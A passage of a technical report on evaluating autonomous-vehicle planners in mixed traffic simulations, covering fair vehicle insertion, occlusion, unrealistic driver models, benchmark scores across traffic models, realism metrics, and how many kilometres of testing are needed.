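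No planner could have avoided a crash with a car that appeared in the space its own car already occupied. Counting these crashes as planning errors makes every planner look worse and may also change their ranking, because a planner that drives faster or strays further from the recording will probably have more of them. Leaving out every crash with a new vehicle would also be wrong, because some of these vehicles appear far enough away for a competent planner to respond.

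### What makes an insertion fair

These failures suggest some conditions for a test with several planners:

- A new vehicle appears where a real one could come from, such as the edge of the map, a driveway or a hidden side street.
- The gaps ahead and behind satisfy the planners of both vehicles. If one fleet's settings require 32.0 m and the other's 40.4 m, the simulator uses the longer distance.
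- The vehicle enters at a speed that suits the traffic and lets it stop for the next junction.
- It has a destination, and its planner has as much history as it needs.
- The simulator removes a vehicle only when no other vehicle can see it or is reacting to it, and never because it is stuck, has crashed or has moved implausibly.
- The results list every delayed insertion and every removal, and report collisions soon after an insertion separately.

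In the RSS example, the rear car may take 0.5 s to respond and another 5.25 s to stop, so any collision within about 6 s of a vehicle's insertion is worth examining.

Comparisons between planners should also use the same schedule of arrivals. The traffic will still differ, because a planner that leaves longer gaps makes room for more vehicles to enter around it. Running each planner with many different schedules would show whether a difference between planners is larger than this effect.

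### What to assume about vehicles out of view

A car emerging from behind a bus is a fair test, because a real driver has to be ready for it. RSS covers this case in its rule about being careful where visibility is poor. A planner can follow this rule by choosing a speed that would still be safe if a vehicle were just beyond the edge of its visible area.

Suppose a car can see 40 m ahead on a narrow street with a bend, and it responds and brakes like the rear car in the RSS example. If the bend could hide only a parked van, the car can drive at about 15 m/s and still stop in time. If the bend could hide an oncoming car, both cars need room to stop. If each has 20 m, the limit falls to about 10 m/s.

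That limit works only if the other company's planner makes the same assumption. If the oncoming car prepares only for parked vans and drives at 15 m/s, the two vehicles need 60 m between them but have only 40 m.

The planner also needs limits on what a hidden vehicle might do. It can reasonably assume that hidden vehicles may be anywhere they could legally be, travelling at up to the speed limit, and that they respond and brake within the same bounds as visible ones.

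A vehicle that disappears from view needs different treatment because the planner has already detected it. The planner should treat the vehicle as still present, somewhere it could have reached since it was last visible. This requires memory, which not every planner has. The better-performing Tartu network uses only the current observation, so it has no record of a car that has just passed behind a van. It didn't need one in training, where it received perfect information about the vehicles around it. Sisask and colleagues conclude that planners for real streets must also be trained with hidden objects and detection errors.

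## Would safe coexistence in a simulation carry over to the road?

A simulated collision may come from replayed drivers, the order in which a program computes the cars' decisions, or a vehicle that appears in the wrong place. A careful researcher can remove most of these faults. Judging what a collision-free run means for real cars is harder, because that depends on how well the simulation represents people, sensors and rare events.

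### Simulated drivers that cannot crash

Many models of human drivers are built so that collisions cannot happen. Ivanchev, Braud and colleagues (2019) criticize the IDM, older car-following formulas and the lane-changing rule MOBIL for this in *On the Need for Novel Tools and Models for Mixed Traffic Analysis*. When a simulated car has no safe way out, such a model makes it brake harder than any real car could.

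In the simulation, another car might pull out at 5 m/s, 10 m ahead of the IDM car from the earlier examples, which is travelling at 20 m/s. A real car braking at 8 m/s² would hit the slower one at a relative speed of about 8 m/s, even if its driver reacted instantly. The IDM formula gives a braking rate of about 190 m/s², roughly twenty times what tyres allow, so the simulated cars never touch. If a robotaxi had pulled out too late, the simulation would record no collision and the robotaxi's planner would look safe.

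Ivanchev and colleagues built a simulator called BEHAVE, in which the simulated human drivers' attention and aggression vary at random over time. Their preferred speed also varies, whereas most models keep it constant, and they slow down and leave longer gaps when visibility is poor. They can crash because of inattention. However, the first version simulates only an endless stretch of motorway, and the paper doesn't compare its crash rate with a real one.

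A simpler remedy is to cap braking at a realistic value. Crashes then become possible, but their number depends on how often the simulated people look away, a rate that has to be measured. Models that learn from recordings crash too often. In the self-play experiments described earlier, copies of the imitation model SMART collided in 6.1% of short scenes, far more often than real drivers do. With either kind of model, the number of collisions may reflect the simulated people's behavior more than the planner's.

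A simulation can still be useful for comparing planners when its absolute crash rates are wrong. If planner A crashes half as often as planner B in the same simulated traffic, A may well be safer on a road too. This inference holds only if the ranking stays the same when the traffic changes.

### Scores that change with the traffic

Two groups tested this on nuPlan, a widely used benchmark built from about 1,300 hours of recorded driving. It gives a planner up to 100 points per scene for progress, comfort and keeping clear of other vehicles, and zero if the planner causes a collision or leaves the road. The surrounding cars normally use the IDM. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, replaced them with SMART. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, used a diffusion model instead. Both groups ran the same set of hard scenes, which an earlier team had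 chosen because PDM-Closed scored badly in them:

| Planner | IDM traffic, then SMART traffic | IDM traffic, then diffusion traffic |
|---|---|---|
| IDM (rules) | 62, 55 | 62, 57 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 76, 74 | 75, 67 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 59, 58 | 60, 73 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 68, 63 | 69, 76 |
| The recorded human drive | 69, 64 | 69, 86 |

In both studies, rule-based planners did worse among learned driver models. The results differed for planners that imitate people, which did slightly worse in SMART traffic and much better in diffusion traffic. PDM-Closed beat Diffusion Planner in the first study and lost to it in the second.

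The last row, where the ego vehicle repeats what the human driver did, suggests a reason. In nuPlan-R, only the vehicles that interact most with the ego vehicle react to it, and the rest follow their recordings. The scene therefore probably stays close to the original, where the human's path worked well, and a planner that imitates people would benefit too. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) gives a related explanation. Parts of the nuPlan score compare the planner with the recorded human, so the score can change when traffic drifts from the recording, even if the planner drives equally well.

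IDM traffic can also make a planner look worse than it is. An IDM car ignores vehicles in neighbouring lanes, so it doesn't make room when the planner's car needs to change lanes. On an easier set of scenes, Hagedorn and colleagues found that most planners scored lower overall in SMART traffic than in IDM traffic, but several scored higher in lane changes and some kinds of turn.

The largest drops came in dense traffic. CaRL, a planner that learned by trial and error among IDM cars, had the highest overall scores in the study. But when it had to change lanes in dense traffic, its score fell from 66 among IDM cars to 29 among SMART cars. There were only ten such scenes, and some may have had no safe gap, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The drop fits the self-play results, in which planners did best in the traffic they had trained with.

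### Scooters and pedestrians

Even in nuPlan's reactive mode, pedestrians and cyclists only repeat their recorded movements. The benchmark's paper, *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), explains that such road users are often uncooperative and hard to model. Pedestrians and cyclists make up most of the traffic on many of the world's streets.

Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *HetroD*, recorded 17.5 hours of drone video at six busy places in Taiwan, where scooters outnumber cars. About 70% of the road users in the data are pedestrians, cyclists or riders of scooters and motorcycles. The researchers ran two rule-based planners in 4,420 scenes from these recordings and compared the results with nuPlan, on a scale from 0 to 1:

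| Planner | Score on nuPlan | Score on HetroD | At-fault collisions on nuPlan | At-fault collisions on HetroD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.6% | 7.4% |
| PDM-Closed | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.6% | 4.0% |

Collisions became about five times as common for the IDM and nearly seven times as common for PDM-Closed. More than half of PDM-Closed's collisions on HetroD were sideways contacts with riders or pedestrians. A planner that responds mainly to the vehicle ahead can do little to avoid a scooter that squeezes past.

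The scores would probably have dropped further if Chen and colleagues hadn't switched off the penalty for leaving the road, which these planners often did on narrow streets. However, the surrounding traffic was replayed from logs and couldn't react to the planners, which may have added collisions that real riders would have avoided. The streets also differed from those in nuPlan, and the researchers picked demanding scenes. The experiment therefore shows that a good score in one place doesn't carry over to another, but not how much of the drop is due to the scooters.

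Researchers can test each planner in several kinds of traffic, as *Driving is a Game* (2025) does with log replay, IDM cars and SMART cars. A planner that does well in all three is more likely to do well on the road than one that does well only among IDM cars. Still, success in three imperfect models is weaker evidence than success in one model known to be right, so it matters how researchers judge the realism of simulated traffic.

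### How the Waymo challenge scores realism

The usual measure is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC). Waymo's *Sim Agents* explains the procedure:

1. A model receives one second of recorded traffic and a map.
2. It simulates 32 different versions of the next eight seconds, moving every road user including Waymo's own car.
3. For each road user, the scoring program collects the simulated values of features such as speed, distance to the nearest object, collisions and running a red light.
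4. It works out how probable the recorded value of each feature was, judging by the 32 simulated versions.

The final score is a weighted average,

$$\text{score}=\sum_k w_k L_k$$

where $L_k$ is the average probability for feature $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. For example, if the recorded car didn't collide but 8 of its 32 simulated versions did, its collision feature gets about 24/32, or 0.75.

Waymo is not holding a formal challenge in 2026 but has kept the leaderboard open, according to Waymo's *Challenges*. The scores below come from *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), except for AutoWorld's, which is from *AutoWorld* (2026):

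| What moves the traffic | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Constant velocity for everyone | 0.399 |
| SMART-R1, a fine-tuned version of SMART | 0.786 |
| AutoWorld, which also uses laser scans of the scene | 0.787 |
| The recorded traffic itself | 0.833 |

The rule-based simulator SUMO scored 0.653 on the 2024 version of the test, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). The best models' scores now differ only in the third or fourth decimal place.

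Simulated drivers have closed most of the gap to the recordings, but the recordings contain errors. Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, checked 5,000 scenes and found an apparent collision in 4.2% of the recorded paths and a departure from the road in 16.3%. Almost all the collisions must be labelling errors, since the data comes from normal driving. Cornelisse then scored an imaginary driver that copied every human exactly, except that it never collided or left the road. This driver scored only 0.72, well below an exact copy that kept the errors. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes the same problem in a real model, where a safer version scored lower because the recorded car seemed to have hit the edge of the road.

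A planner can therefore score well despite poor safety. In Cornelisse and colleagues' evaluation, SMART scored 0.755 and the self-play planners that used some human data scored about 0.725, although SMART collided far more often.

### Why realism doesn't establish safety in rare events

Even with perfect labels, the score would barely reflect rare events. Suppose a model's drivers have one extra crash per million kilometres. At 50 km/h a car covers 111 m in eight seconds, so the extra crash appears in about one of every nine million simulated futures. Collisions have a quarter of the total weight, so the score falls by about 0.00000003. That is too small to show on any leaderboard, but one extra crash per million kilometres could make a robotaxi company's car unacceptable.

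The challenge also does not test how simulated drivers respond to an unfamiliar car. Waymo requires one part of the model to control Waymo's car and a separate part to control everyone else, so that the second part could in principle work with new versions of the car's software. But each entrant supplies both parts and can train them together.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, took the ego vehicle away from the model. In 2,636 scenes, they made it follow a path that differed from the recording, for instance by turning another way or braking earlier. They then counted the surrounding vehicles that hit it and were at fault:

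| What moves the surrounding vehicles | Collisions per scene when the model also drives the ego vehicle | Collisions per scene when the ego vehicle follows a different path |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| CAT-K | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| MTR, a motion forecaster | 0.078 | 0.146 |
| Recordings | – | 0.983 |

SMART's collisions rose elevenfold when the simulation included a vehicle it didn't control. MTR performed much worse than SMART when each model controlled all the traffic, but almost as well when there was an outside vehicle on the road. Zhang and colleagues conclude that greater realism doesn't ensure better reactions.

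The researchers chose scenes in which ignoring the ego vehicle would usually cause a crash, so these rates are much higher than in ordinary traffic. The ego vehicle also kept to its path whatever the others did, whereas a real planner would often have braked. Still, the result matters for mixed traffic because a rival company's robotaxi is such an outsider.

Waymo presents the challenge as a test of realistic traffic, not of safe driving, and it does rule out models that nobody should use, such as constant velocity. Cornelisse suggests keeping the idea but treating collisions as a separate requirement and adding measures of how drivers accept gaps, yield and negotiate. Those measures would be more useful for studying standoffs than a small gain in realism.

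### Perfect perception

Many tests give planners the exact positions of other road users. nuPlan, for example, moves vehicles as objects on a map and produces no camera or laser images, so, as Hagedorn and colleagues point out, it can't test perception.

The data can include vehicles that the planner's car could not have detected. *AutoWorld* explains that software labels the nuPlan and Waymo recordings afterwards and can track a vehicle while it is hidden from the recording car. A planner given these tracks can brake for a car behind a van before any sensor could detect it.

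This is a particular problem when two automated cars meet. Suppose each fails to detect the other in 1% of encounters. If the failures are independent, both cars miss each other in only one encounter in 10,000, and otherwise at least one can brake. But a parked van that blocks one car's view of the other usually blocks the other car's view too. In the worst case, both cars fail in the same 1% of encounters, a hundred times as often. A simulation that adds separate random errors to each car's observations would leave out this correlation.

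*AutoWorld* provides some evidence that hidden objects matter, though for simulated traffic, not for planners. In scenes where much was hidden, a model that used only the tracks of road users had a collision rate of 58%. Adding laser scans cut the rate to 43%, and it was 15% for AutoWorld, which also predicts how the space around the car will change.

Perfect perception is useful for isolating planning errors, as in DoppelTest, but planners that avoid each other with perfect information may fail to do so without it. Simulators such as CARLA can produce sensor images, but this takes far more computing power, which limits how many kilometres a company can simulate.

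### How many kilometres are enough?

Suppose a mixture of planners has a failure rate of $p$ per kilometre. The probability of driving $n$ kilometres without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}$$

This drops to 5% when $pn=\ln 20\approx 3$. After $n$ kilometres without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about $3/n$. To show a rate below one failure per million kilometres, the mixture has to drive 3 million kilometres without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million kilometres.

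Each mixture needs its own test, because planners that are safe with one partner may not be safe with another. Five planners form

$$\binom{6}{2}=15\ \text{pairs}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\binom{7}{3}=35\ \text{groups of three}$$

if copies of the same planner may meet. These 50 mixtures need 150 million clean kilometres. When one company updates its software, 5 of the pairs and 15 of the groups need testing again. If all five companies release an update every month, none of the results stays valid for longer than that.

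Simple models can cover the 150 million vehicle kilometres needed for all the mixtures in about 20 days. BEHAVE simulated 7.5 million in 24 hours on one core of a laptop, but its cars followed simple formulas on an endless motorway. A full planner that runs in real time, at an average of 50 km/h, would need almost seven years for each mixture and about 340 years for all of them. A thousand computers could do it in four months, but the software would have changed by then.

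Most of those kilometres would also be uneventful. Driving 3 million kilometres alone doesn't test how a car interacts with other companies' cars, so testers should count encounters as well as distance. Search tools such as EVITA and DoppelTest find failures faster, but to turn their results into a failure rate, testers have to estimate how often each kind of encounter happens on a real road.

The most promising alternative to testing mixtures one by one is for all companies to agree on limits such as the RSS braking rates. Each company could then test whether its own planner stays within them whatever the others do. Five planners would need five sets of tests, and an update to one planner would mean repeating only its own set. Standoffs would still need testing in mixtures, because the RSS proof covers only collisions. But they are less dangerous and probably more common, so fewer kilometres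 might be enough.

### Encounters between companies on real streets

The Austin standoffs of October and November 2026 don't show how often rival companies' cars block each other, because nobody has counted the times the same fleets met without trouble. People are also more likely to film a jam than two robotaxis passing each other smoothly.

Since 2021, the US road safety agency NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, so a crash between two companies' cars should leave a record. A standoff without contact would not. A crash report can show where the cars collided and how badly. To find out whether each car's planning software had wrongly predicted the other car's movements, an investigator would also need both cars' observations, predictions and plans.

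The absence of crashes is weak evidence at first. If two fleets go a year without colliding, the same rule gives an upper bound of three collisions a year on their true rate, and only if neither company changed its software during that year. Waymo's record of 271 million miles adds less than it seems to, because only part of it concerns rival robotaxis. If one in every thousand vehicles around Waymo's cars belonged to a rival fleet, that part would be worth only about 271,000 miles.

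Real encounters could be more useful for checking simulations. The three companies in the October standoff could give their planning software and the cars' starting positions to a neutral laboratory, which could recreate the encounter in a model of that street. If the simulated cars also got stuck, the simulation would have reproduced at least one real failure. If they drove past each other every time, the model would be missing something that mattered on the street, such as a sensor error, a delay or an instruction from remote staff.
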